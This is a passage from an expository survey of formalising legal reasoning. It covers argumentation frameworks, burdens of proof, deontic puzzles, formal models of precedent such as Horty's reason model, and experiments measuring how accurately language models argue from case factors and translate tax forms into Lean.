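Arguments that use several rules can be compared in more than one way, and the choice of method can decide who wins. Suppose the seller's argument relies first on an employee's recollection and then on a statute, while the buyer's relies first on a courier's record and then on a clause in the contract. The rules behind these steps are ranked from strongest to weakest: statute, courier's record, contract clause, recollection. The "last-link" principle compares only the rules that produce the conflicting conclusions, so the seller wins because the statute outranks the clause. The "weakest-link" principle, in one standard version, compares all the defeasible rules in each argument, so the buyer wins because the recollection ranks below both of the buyer's rules. A solver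 can apply either principle, but someone has to choose one first.

### Burdens and standards of proof

Argument C in the dispute over the machine assumes that the buyer reported the defect too late. Suppose the parties disagree about this.

- M: The seller's clerk remembers no call in the first month, so the buyer did not report the defect in time.
- N: The buyer's manager remembers calling the day after delivery, so the buyer reported it in time.

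M and N attack each other. N also attacks C, because C relies on M. If the two memories are equally credible, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. But a court must still decide the case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that rules on the burden of proof determine which party bears the consequences when a fact remains unproven.

A simple way to model this is to use the burden of proof to break ties. If the arguments for and against a fact are equally strong, we delete the attacks from the argument of the party who has to prove the fact.

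| Burden of proof | Accepted arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | none | no decision |
| The buyer must prove that it reported in time | A, C, M | the buyer owes €20,000 |
| The seller must prove that the buyer did not | B, N | the buyer owes nothing |

The arguments are the same in all three rows. In the abstract, either party could reasonably bear the burden of proof on C. Parties generally have to prove their own claims, which might suggest that the seller should prove C. But courts may also consider how hard it is to prove a negative, such as that nobody called, and many legal systems make exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers.

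PROLEG, a system by Ken Satoh and colleagues, builds such rules into a version of Prolog. According to *PYTHEN* (2026), it implements a Japanese theory of how judges allocate the burden of proof when information is incomplete. Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false. This caused problems with the Nationality Act's rule on abandoned babies, but it is useful here, provided that the programmer writes the rules so that the party with the burden must prove the fact.

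A standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence has to be. Carneades, a system by Thomas Gordon and Douglas Walton, handles standards by giving arguments numerical weights. Suppose the buyer bears the burden of proof, N has a weight of 0.6 and M has 0.4. The buyer wins if N only has to outweigh M, but loses if the law requires clear and convincing evidence, which we might model as a lead of at least 0.3. If N had a weight of 0.7, the buyer would meet that higher standard too. The calculation is exact, but nobody can say with any precision whether a manager's memory deserves 0.6 or 0.7.

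### Duties that arise from a breach

Legal rules also create duties, which deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has difficulty representing. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle in 1963, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't go. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

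A contract to deliver goods has the same structure. Let *d* mean that the seller delivers on time, *p* mean that it pays compensation for not doing so, and O mean "it ought to be that".

```
1.  O(d)              the seller ought to deliver on time
2.  O(d → not p)      it ought to be that, if it delivers, it does not pay
3.  not d → O(p)      if it does not deliver, it ought to pay
4.  not d             it does not deliver
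```

In standard deontic logic, O(*d*) and O(*d* → *q*) together give O(*q*). Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O(not *p*), while lines 3 and 4 give O(*p*). In English, the four lines describe an ordinary breach of contract, but in this logic they contradict one another because nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

Rewriting line 3 as O(not *d* → *p*), to match line 2, removes the contradiction. But the new line follows from line 1 alone, as does O(not *d* → *q*) for any *q*. The logic would then contain a duty to burn down the warehouse if the goods are late, just as it would contain a duty to pay compensation. Rewriting line 2 as *d* → O(not *p*) fails similarly, because it follows from line 4 regardless of the contract's terms.

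Remedies such as damages, penalties and restitution are often duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty. To encode them, a programmer has to distinguish breaking a duty from falling under an exception to it. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use an Australian telecoms code under which a supplier must not close a complaint unless, for example, the customer consents. Consent removes the duty, but if the supplier closes the complaint without consent or another exception, the duty has to remain in the program as the reason why the supplier did something wrong.

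Another shortcut is to encode a single duty to deliver or pay damages. A seller who paid damages instead of delivering would then have fully complied with the contract. Holmes came close to this view when he described a contractual duty as a prediction that a person who doesn't perform will have to pay damages. Many lawyers disagree, and using this encoding would mean siding with Holmes without saying so.

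Dates solve some cases, such as when a seller has a duty to deliver until 1 May and a duty to pay from 2 May. They don't help when both duties apply at once, as when a lease forbids dogs but requires a tenant who keeps one anyway to use a lead on the stairs. Some logics therefore represent an obligation as relative to a condition, or link a duty to the one that compensates for its breach. Defeasible Deontic Logic, which Horner and colleagues use, has compensatory obligations of this kind.

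### What a machine can certify

A program can certify that a conclusion is accepted given the listed arguments, attacks and priorities, and the chosen burdens of proof and method of comparison, but not that nobody will find another counterargument. In Lean, by contrast, new facts never undo a proof from the stated premises.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher compare a mathematical proof with a legal dispute. In the first example, a language model produces a Lean proof that 474,397,531 is prime. In the second, it reads four briefs from *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case about whether a disabled woman could sue a hotel over its booking website when she never meant to stay there. The model extracts 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 support relations, then writes a program to check the result.

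Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to judge whether that check can be trusted, and only part of it can. The program confirms that every attack links two arguments on the list, but it also prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing any dates. When the user asks which arguments survive all attacks, the model answers that one argument receives five attacks and that 21 arguments favour Laufer while 19 favour the hotel. It doesn't name any extensions. The number of arguments on each side doesn't determine which ones survive, since one unanswered attack can defeat an argument that ten others support.

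Even a correct calculation would not have predicted the outcome. In December 2023 the Supreme Court disposed of the case as moot because Laufer had dropped her suits, and did not decide whether she had been entitled to sue. The core of Bowers and Ludäscher's published graph has no argument about mootness.

A program can rule out further counterarguments if somebody first limits where they may come from. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a system that the Dutch police use to take reports of online fraud. The system has fixed rules and a fixed list of possible further facts. A conclusion is "stable" if no combination of those facts would change its status. For example, a person who never paid cannot be a victim of fraud under the rules, whatever their other answers, so no further questions are needed.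 In the dispute over the machine, the conclusion that the buyer owes €20,000 is not stable if the list includes "the seller knew about the defect", so a lawyer would know to ask about that next. But stability covers only the listed facts and the program's rules, and a court may accept an argument based on neither.

A user can define Dung's frameworks inside Lean and prove results about them, so someone might object that the contrast with Lean is artificial. Lean could verify both of the following statements about the contract dispute, where each bracketed list gives the attacks.

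```
grounded({A, B, C},    [B→A, C→B])       = {A, C}
grounded({A, B, C, D}, [B→A, C→B, D→C])  = {B, D}
```

Both are ordinary theorems about different graphs, so the second doesn't refute the first. When the buyer raises argument D, the first theorem stays true but no longer describes the dispute. Encoding the logic in Lean makes the calculation very reliable and allows general proofs, such as a proof that no grounded extension contains two arguments that attack each other. It doesn't prove that the buyer owes the money, because the list of arguments is still an input.

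Automated solvers can also apply defeasible legal rules. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) does this with both SMT solvers and answer set programming, a relative of Prolog. Mistakes are probably much more likely in the arguments and priorities that people enter than in the calculation. Deveci and colleagues compared their software with a separately written program on 11,400 evaluations, and the grounded results matched every time.

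### Checking the output of language models

Sartor writes that research on formal argumentation has not yet had a major impact on legal practice, mainly because legal knowledge is hard to formalise. Sartor suggests that language models could help.

Models still make mistakes when they reason about arguments that can be defeated, which is one reason to give the reasoning itself to a solver. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,440 problems in ASPIC+. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of them completely, but only 57.5% of those in which it had to find where the support for a claim fails and which arguments defeat it. The tests didn't include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones, and almost all the problems used symbols instead of ordinary language.

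Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, using the software's verdicts as rewards. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks such as constructing an attack or a defence, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on analysing existing arguments. On a separate test in ordinary language, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence warranted it, before or after training.

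Other researchers have the model write a program and leave the reasoning to a solver. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a model writes answer set programs and corrects them using the solver's error messages. This improved on the models alone by a relative 52% on average, with a particular advantage on problems with defaults and exceptions. For law, Cao, Ho and colleagues propose teams of model agents that build a graph of attacking and supporting arguments with numerical strengths, so that a user can challenge individual arguments (*Neuro-Symbolic Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Contestable Legal Reasoning*, 2026).

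Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* uses a defeasible logic program to check an answer a language model has already given. The model translates background knowledge and its own answer into strict and defeasible rules. A solver then determines whether counterarguments defeat the answer, and if they do, the system flags it as a hallucination. Another version weights the arguments by their role in the text, so a main point counts for more than background.

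Galitsky tested the system on three sets of 1,000 questions and answers, none of them about law. He had altered half of the items in each set by adding details that didn't fit. The table gives the F1 score for detecting the altered items.

| Dataset | GPT-5 alone | With the logic program | With weights as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Medicine | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
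| Everyday inferences | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

These gains are measured against a very weak baseline. Since half of the items are spoiled, a program that flagged every answer would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67. GPT-5 alone did worse than this program on all three sets, and on everyday inferences the full system only matched the program.

The artificial errors also make the task easier than it would be in practice. Galitsky puts the natural rate of hallucinations in the original datasets below 1%. A detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers would have an F1 score of 0.80 on the balanced sets. Among 1,000 answers with ten real errors, it would flag eight of the errors and 198 correct answers.

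The translation would cause a further problem with legal briefs. Galitsky's system turns the main statements of a text into strict rules or facts and the supporting statements into defeasible ones. This may suit a medical note, where the main statement is often an established diagnosis, but the main statement in a brief is usually what the other side disputes. The logic does not allow any argument that contradicts the strict part of the program. If a brief's main claim is that a contract is void, and the system enters this as a strict fact, the solver cannot construct the argument that the contract is binding.

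## Can reasoning from precedent be formalised?

The parties to the dispute over the defective machine disagreed about facts and exceptions, but they could look up the rules. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, lawyers often have to find the rule in earlier decisions. A brief may argue that the court has to follow another court's decision in a similar case from ten years ago. Before a program can check this argument, somebody has to write down what the earlier court settled.

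### What a precedent decides

A judgment sets out the facts, the outcome and the court's reasons. The part that binds later courts is the holding, or ratio decidendi, and the rest is obiter dicta, things said in passing. Tyler (2020) reports in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* that most American courts treat a statement as a holding only if it was necessary for the outcome, while several state courts and one federal court of appeals include any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. Suppose a court dismisses a claim because it was filed too late, but also rules that the contract was valid. The ruling on validity was not needed for the dismissal, so it binds later courts only under the broader definition.

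Lawyers can also state the same holding more or less generally. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposed snail. The House of Lords held that, if this was true, the manufacturer could be liable to her although she had no contract with it. The holding might be any of these:

- A manufacturer of drinks in opaque bottles must take care to keep snails out.
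- A manufacturer of food or drink must take care that it is fit to consume.
- A manufacturer must take care that its products are safe if consumers will receive them without a chance to inspect them.
- Everyone must take care not to injure people whom they can foresee harming.

All four versions fit the facts and the outcome. In 1935 the Privy Council applied the decision to a man who had developed a skin disease from woollen underwear. That ruling excluded the first two versions but did not settle how far the principle extended beyond products.

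A later court can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to apply it because of a relevant difference between the cases. A court with the authority can overrule the precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists the question of when two cases count as the same among the main philosophical problems in this area. No two cases are identical, so a court that wants to avoid a precedent can always find some difference.

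The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed two limits on this freedom. A later court may only narrow the earlier rule by adding a condition, and the narrowed rule must still produce the original result in the original case. Grant Lamond argues in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that precedents don't create rules. In his view, the earlier court decided how the reasons balanced in the case before it, and later courts have to treat that decision as correct.

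### Cases as lists of factors

Computer scientists began formalising reasoning from precedent with disputes over trade secrets. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that compares disputes by their factors, which are recurring fact patterns that favour one side. For example, an agreement not to disclose the information favours the plaintiff, and being able to work out the secret by taking the product apart favours the defendant. HYPO finds precedents that share factors with a new dispute and produces an argument in three parts. The plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant distinguishes it and cites a counterexample, and the plaintiff distinguishes the counterexample.

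The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) represents the *Yokana* case, a real trade-secret dispute, as F7 ∧ F10 ∧ F16 ∧ ¬Pla. This means that a former employee took materials to a new employer, the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret, others could reverse-engineer the product, and the plaintiff lost. The formula leaves out most of the judgment, including which of these facts the judges thought decisive.

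CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s to teach law students to argue, adds a hierarchy above the factors. For example, locking documents away and making a rival sign a confidentiality agreement both support the more general point that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. If the defendant objects that the plaintiff in the precedent had an agreement and this plaintiff had none, the plaintiff can reply that the locks served the same purpose. This is another form of the old dispute about levels of generality, and whoever writes the hierarchy decides which replies are available.

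### Horty's reason model

HYPO and CATO generate arguments for both sides but don't define when precedent binds a court. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) does, building on an idea of Lamond's. Under this definition, each decision establishes that the court's reason outweighs all the reasons for the losing side.

```
A case consists of
  X   the factors present
  s   the side that won
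  U   the court's reason: one or more factors in X that favour s

Let L be the factors in X that favour the losing side.
The case ranks V above W, written W < V, whenever
  V is a set of factors favouring s that includes all of U, and
  W is a set of factors taken from L.
```

*V* can add factors to *U*, and *W* can omit factors from *L*, because either change only strengthens the winner's side relative to the loser's. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it yields both *W* < *V* and *V* < *W* for some pair. A court facing a new case may decide for either side, on any reason, as long as adding its decision keeps the collection consistent.

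A body of precedent can be checked for consistency by comparing pairs of decisions for opposite sides. Under the definition of consistency, two such decisions conflict exactly when the facts of each include the reason given for the other. A thousand cases contain at most 250,000 opposing pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare almost at once. Heydari and Leowald suggest using an SMT solver instead, because they treat the check as a search over pairs of opposing reasons. With 26 factors, there are 2²⁶ such pairs of reasons, or about 67 million.

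Horty later showed, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, that this model leaves courts exactly as much freedom as Raz's two limits do. Heydari and Leowald cite Horty but want to encode rules rather than rankings of reasons. Given this result, they could represent a precedent as a rule and each later distinction as an exception to it.

### Three disputes about trade secrets

The following example adapts two precedents from *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022). In each row, "I" stands for an invented case name. In all three cases, a manufacturer sues a rival for copying a design.

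| I | Factors for the manufacturer | Factors for the rival | Winner and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valve* | the rival signed a confidentiality agreement; the rival bribed an employee | the manufacturer revealed the design in negotiations; others could reverse-engineer it | the manufacturer, because of the agreement |
| *Lamp* | the manufacturer took security measures | others could reverse-engineer the design | the rival, because of reverse engineering |
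| *Pump* | the rival signed a confidentiality agreement; the manufacturer took security measures | others could reverse-engineer the design | not yet decided |

The two precedents give these rankings, among others:

```
Valve:  {reverse engineering} < {agreement}
Lamp:   {security} < {reverse engineering}
```

The court in *Pump* must decide for the manufacturer. The only possible reason to decide for the rival is reverse engineering, which would have to outrank the agreement, but under *Valve* the agreement outranks reverse engineering. The court must also base its decision on the agreement, with or without the security measures, because under *Lamp* reverse engineering outranks the security measures alone.

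If the manufacturer in *Pump* had also shown the design at a public trade fair, the case would be open, because no court has weighed public disclosure in any of the precedents.

| Possible decision in *Pump* | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| For the manufacturer, because of the agreement | yes |
| For the manufacturer, because of the security measures | no, conflicts with *Lamp* |
| For the rival, because of reverse engineering | no, conflicts with *Valve* |
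| For the rival, because of the public disclosure | yes |

A program can therefore rule out bad arguments even when it cannot determine which side wins. Heydari and Leowald want their kernel to check that an analogy is "well-formed", and this would give the phrase one exact meaning.

The results depend on the model of precedent, however. In Horty's result model, the reason includes every factor on the winning side, so a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the same party. The bribe is therefore part of the reason in *Valve*. Nobody bribed anyone in *Pump*, so the case would be open even without the trade fair. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) also describes a "strict" model, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies. Under that model, *Valve* and *Lamp* would require opposite results in *Pump*. Someone has to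 choose among the three models before the program can run, and lawyers may disagree about the choice.

### Does precedent narrow open texture?

Heydari and Leowald use Horty's account to argue that courts gradually make more of the law verifiable. Their example is Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. Suppose a court holds that the ban covers a moped because its motor and speed endanger pedestrians, and that this danger outweighs its recreational use. A later court must apply the ban to a motorised scooter that is just as dangerous. It cannot apply the ban to a child's tricycle, which presents no reason for a ban. The case of an ambulance is still open because no court has weighed its emergency function. Each new decision extends the ranking of reasons, so fewer cases should remain open.

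Within the model, this is correct as long as the list of factors stays fixed and no court overrules anything. A consistent new precedent can settle more cases and never reopens a settled one. Adding a factor, however, can reduce the share of cases that existing precedents settle. The trade-secret example began with five factors, which can be present or absent in 32 combinations. *Valve* settles 16 of these and *Lamp* another four, or 63% in total. Adding public disclosure as a sixth factor doubles the number of combinations to 64, of which the same two precedents settle only 24, or 38%.

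If the court in *Pump* then decides for the rival because of the public disclosure, the number rises to 36 (56%), or to 32 (50%) if it decides for the manufacturer because of the agreement. In this example, neither decision makes up for the share lost when the new factor appeared. Real disputes are not spread evenly over the combinations, and most may fall where the law is already settled, but lawyers with weak cases have good reason to look for new factors.

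Heydari and Leowald concede that the formalisation has to be fine-grained enough to capture the facts that matter in practice, and they expect the growth of precedent to achieve this eventually. Their strongest example is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), after which a court can hardly treat growing marijuana for personal medical use as beyond Congress's commerce power. The example is persuasive for people who do the same thing as the growers in *Raich*, but how far the decision reaches beyond them again depends on the level of generality.

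### The dredge and the floating home

They also borrow an example from Horty about the word "vessel". In *DiGiovanni v. Traylor Brothers* (1992), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit held that people who work on a barge or other float whose main business is not navigation or commerce count as seamen only if the craft is in transit when they are injured.

Willard Stewart was an engineer on the Super Scoop, a floating dredge that was digging a trench for a road tunnel under Boston Harbor. He was working on a silt barge when it collided with the dredge and threw him through a hatch. He could sue his employer for negligence as a seaman only if the dredge was a vessel. The First Circuit considered itself bound by *DiGiovanni* and rejected his claim, because the dredge was mainly for construction and was not moving at the time. Heydari and Leowald treat the dredge's status as a once-open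 question that precedent had settled. They add in a footnote that the Supreme Court later reversed the result.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the First Circuit in *Stewart v. Dutra Construction Co* (2005), and all eight justices who took part agreed that the dredge was a vessel. A definition that Congress enacted in 1873 covers any watercraft "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on water". It does not require that transport be the main purpose or that the craft be moving, so both parts of the First Circuit's test were wrong. A program that contained *DiGiovanni* would have correctly certified how the First Circuit had to decide, but it would have been wrong about whether the dredge was a vessel.

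A larger collection of cases might have revealed the problem. The U.S. Supreme Court cited its own 1907 decision that floating dredges were vessels, and a 1919 decision in which the First Circuit itself had classed a type of dredge as one. A consistency check could have flagged the clash between these decisions and *DiGiovanni* if the encoder had used a single term for "vessel". But the First Circuit believed that the word had a narrower meaning in claims by seamen than in another part of maritime law. An encoder who shared this belief would have entered two separate terms, and the program would have found no conflict.

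The 2005 decision in *Stewart* did not settle what counts as a vessel. Fane Lozman lived in a plywood floating home with French doors and no rudder or engine, and the city that owned the marina sued under maritime law for docking fees. The Eleventh Circuit held that the home was a vessel because it could float and move under tow. In 2013 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the statements in *Stewart* about purpose and movement were never meant as "a universal set of sufficient conditions". The Court asked instead whether a reasonable observer would consider the structure designed, to a practical degree, for carrying people or things over water. Maass (2013), in *If It Looks Like a Vessel*, explains that *Stewart* had left open whether the owner's intentions count, and that the new test considers only objective facts. The dissenting justices,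 quoted in FreightWaves' *Supreme confusion?*, complained of "real damage to what has long been a settled area of maritime law".

The two opinions describe the same precedent differently. In a 1926 case, the Court had held that a wharfboat, a floating platform secured to the shore, was not a vessel. The 2005 opinion places the wharfboat among craft permanently fixed to the shore. The 2013 opinion describes it as attached, "though not permanently", like the dredge, and treats the dredge's regular use for carrying workers and equipment as the difference that mattered. In a database with a factor for permanent attachment, the wharfboat's entry would therefore depend on which opinion the encoder followed.

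### New factors, conflicting courts and changing weights

The wharfboat also shows how a court can introduce a factor after earlier cases have been decided. If the dredge and the wharfboat match on purpose, movement and attachment, the two cases have identical facts and opposite results. In 2013 the Court removed the contradiction by relying on what each structure was designed to do. An encoder can add such a factor later, but must then check every older case for it, and the older judgments may not mention it. Supporters of formalisation can reply that a program would at least report the contradiction, showing lawyers where the law needs another distinction.

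Courts also contradict one another. Before 2013, the Fifth Circuit had held that a floating casino was not a vessel when its owner meant to moor it indefinitely, and the Eleventh Circuit had held the opposite about another moored boat. A collection containing both decisions is inconsistent, although each court may have followed its own precedents. For such collections, Horty has suggested requiring only that a court add no new inconsistency.

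*When Precedents Clash* (2024) and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* instead attach a court and a date to every case. A program can then ignore decisions that do not bind the present court and use the court hierarchy and the dates to deal with conflicts among the rest. The details vary by country. *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* argues that, for the United States, a superior court's precedents should not be treated like a court's own. An American trial judge narrowing a Supreme Court rule is in a different position from the Supreme Court narrowing its own, but Raz's two limits apply equally to both.

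The importance of a factor can change too. Reverse engineering a pump might once have taken months in a workshop, and a scanner may now do much of the work in a day. A court might reasonably want to weigh the factor differently, but the ranking from *Valve* stays in force until a court with authority overrules it. Real courts face the same restriction, so the model is accurate here. A user can also record how long the reverse engineering would take, as HYPO could with some of its facts, and Horty has extended his model to facts that come in degrees. A precedent about a design that took a year to copy would then not necessarily govern one that took a day. The comparison would be fairer, but precedent would decide fewer cases.

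### How well do language models argue from factors?

Researchers in Pittsburgh, including Ashley, tested whether language models can produce HYPO's three-part arguments. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues generated 90 artificial sets of trade secret cases, each containing a current case and two precedents. They gave the models each case's factors, drawn from a list of 26, so the models did not have to read any judgments. They then used GPT-4.1 to identify the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and compared these with the factors they had supplied.

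In 30 of the sets, a normal argument was possible. Another 30 swapped the order of the precedents. In the last 30, the current case had no factor in common with either precedent, and the model had instructions to output a fixed phrase and stop. The researchers ran eight models in May 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The first two columns below come from the normal sets.

| Model | Invented factors per 100 in the input | Input factors used correctly | Stopped when no argument was possible |
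|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 85.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.6 | 77.5% | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 8.6 | 72.6% | 7 of 30 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 3.6 | 69.5% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 64.6% | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 8.3 | 61.4% | 17 of 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 3.0 | 54.0% | 15 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 | 42.5% | 0 of 30 |

On the first measure, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of over 90% for every model. This overstates the accuracy of models that cite few factors, because they divide the number of invented factors by the number in the input rather than the number the model cited. Roughly one in 15 of the factors GPT-4o-mini cited was invented, compared with about one in eight for Qwen and fewer than one in 200 for GPT-4o. The second measure is harsh, since a good advocate doesn't need to mention every factor in all three cases.

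Swapping the order of the precedents, which should make no legal difference, reduced GPT-4o's use of factors from 85.2% to 76.6%. Six of the other seven models also used fewer. When no argument was possible, most models generated one anyway. The reasoning from DeepSeek's model included a reminder to stop if there were no common factors, but the model then cited two common factors that did not exist.

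A short program could prevent many of these failures by comparing the lists, stopping when they share nothing, and rejecting any factor that is not in the input. It could also run Horty's consistency test. So when somebody has already coded the cases correctly, there is little reason to leave these checks to the model.

Coding the cases is the harder part, and this experiment did not include it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models helped people to identify factors, and say that reliable extraction from real judgments is needed before tests on real documents. Their figures therefore do not measure how often a model reading a fifty-page opinion will miss a factor or misstate the holding. To score models on holdings, researchers would also need an agreed answer. Two careful lawyers could disagree about the holding of *Donoghue*, and on Tyler's evidence the right answer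 can vary between American courts.

### Encoding the case law in one brief

If the dredging company's lawyers had wanted a machine to check a brief that relied on *DiGiovanni* and 14 other decisions, somebody would have had to encode the following.

| Item | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|
| The court, date and outcome of each decision | a court database |
| Whether a later court reversed, overruled or narrowed it | a citation service, with a lawyer reading the later decisions |
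| The legal question it answers | a maritime lawyer |
| The factors present on each side | two lawyers who code the decision separately and compare |
| The reason for the decision | the same two lawyers, though the opponent may disagree |
| The factors in the client's own case | witnesses and documents for the facts, a lawyer for their classification |
| Which courts bind which, and how far a court may distinguish | a lawyer who knows the local doctrine |

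With a list of 26 factors, the 15 decisions alone require 390 yes-or-no entries. If each entry is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 2%. Fortunately, most entries don't affect any particular conclusion, and a program can change them one at a time to find those that do. The original version of *Pump* and its two precedents have 18 entries, counting public disclosure as absent from all three. Only five of them matter:

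- whether the rival in *Pump* signed an agreement;
- whether the design in *Pump* was public;
- whether the rival in *Valve* signed an agreement;
- whether others could reverse-engineer the design in *Valve*;
- whether the rival in *Lamp* signed an agreement, since that would make the two precedents contradict each other.

Checking these five against the judgments and the evidence would take a lawyer much less time than checking all 18, but the lawyer would also need to confirm the court's reason in *Valve*.

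This method cannot find a factor that nobody listed or a decision that nobody entered. American lawyers have a professional duty to tell the court about binding decisions that are directly adverse to their client's position if the other side has not. Whoever signs the brief would therefore have to vouch for the search for decisions as well as the entries. In Stewart's case, the search would have had to find the Supreme Court's 1907 decision about dredges, and the lawyer would have had to decide whether "vessel" meant the same thing there.

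## How accurately do language models translate legal text into logic?

Few clients could pay two lawyers to code every decision in a brief, or wait two months while a programmer encodes one statute. Proof-backed argument is therefore practical only if language models can do most of the translation. Researchers measure the models' accuracy by three standards: whether the code compiles, whether it passes a set of tests, and whether it has the same meaning as the law.

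A line from Virginia's income-tax form shows how much these standards can differ. Among other things, the line counts one exemption for a taxpayer who is 65 or older and one for a spouse of that age. Claude Opus 5.5 translated it into Lean in an experiment by Han and colleagues, and the code compiles. But it looks up the two dates of birth under "YourDOB" and "SpouseDOB", while the labels in the input file end with a colon. The program never finds either date, so nobody gets an exemption for age. The mistake doesn't affect people under 65, so the code would pass any set of tests that contained only such taxpayers.

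A machine can apply the first two standards, but the specification gap keeps it from applying the third.

### What Lean leaves unchecked in mathematics

Mathematicians face the same difficulty, even though their texts are much more precise. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for translating a theorem and its proof into Lean. Lean must accept the file, the proof must have no gaps, the formal theorem must state exactly what the original states, and the formal proof must follow the original reasoning. Lean can certify the first two. Checking the others requires comparing a formal text with an informal one, so they need a separate judge.

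Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. On it, 61.8% of the best system's statements compiled, but only 11.2% matched the meaning of the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, more than four in five of those that compiled had the wrong meaning.

Where a trusted formal version already exists, a program can try to prove that it and the new translation imply each other. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even this proof can mislead. Lean can now prove both that 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, so each implies the other, though neither is a translation of the other. A checker based on mutual implication accepted 94–96% of the pairs chosen because they were equivalent in this way but unrelated in content. A scorer that relies on a language model's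 judgement accepted 42% of the pairs in which a small edit had changed the meaning. The paper's own method, which compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions, accepted no pairs from either set. It reports "inconclusive" when it can't prove the answer.

The first problem affects legal rules less because they are not theorems. Two different rules about the same tax usually give different amounts for some taxpayer, and a solver can find that taxpayer. But the problem returns if the shared background definitions contradict one another, since every rule is then equivalent to every other. Lawyers also rarely have a trusted formal version of a statute to compare a translation with.

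### US tax forms in Lean

In the largest of the legal experiments described here, Han and colleagues translated 26 federal and state tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. Each form consists of numbered boxes, or cells. Some hold facts the taxpayer enters, and the official instructions explain how to compute the rest. A conventional program extracts the cells and creates an empty Lean function for each. A language model then fills in the functions from the instructions.

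The next stage is repair. The system runs the program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, at most two for each form, and compares every cell with its expected value. When a cell is wrong, the model receives the instruction for that cell and an explanation of the mismatch, then rewrites only the function responsible. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. Han and colleagues then freeze the program and test it on returns from TaxCalcBench, a separate collection by certified public accountants.

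They compared this with three simpler methods: the model fills in the return without writing a program, writes a program in a single attempt, or revises the whole program in response to errors ("self-debugging"). The table shows the share of tax year 2025 returns in which every cell was correct.

| Model | No program | No program, with web search | Program, single attempt | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
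|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues emphasise that GPT-6 improved from 66% without formalisation to 100% with it. Most of this gain came before any repair, since GPT-6's first program already got 95% right. Web search alone had raised its score from 38% to 66%, which suggests that it got some returns wrong because it lacked information rather than because it reasoned badly.

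The evidence for cell-by-cell repair is weaker than the evidence for writing a program. Self-debugging also reached 100% with GPT-6, and it did better than cell-by-cell repair with both Claude models and Kimi K3. Only GPT-5.5 gained much from cell-by-cell repair, but for tax year 2024 it scored 35.3% with that method and 72.5% with self-debugging. In that year GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 scored higher with cell-by-cell repair than with self-debugging, but their repaired scores were the same as on their first attempts.

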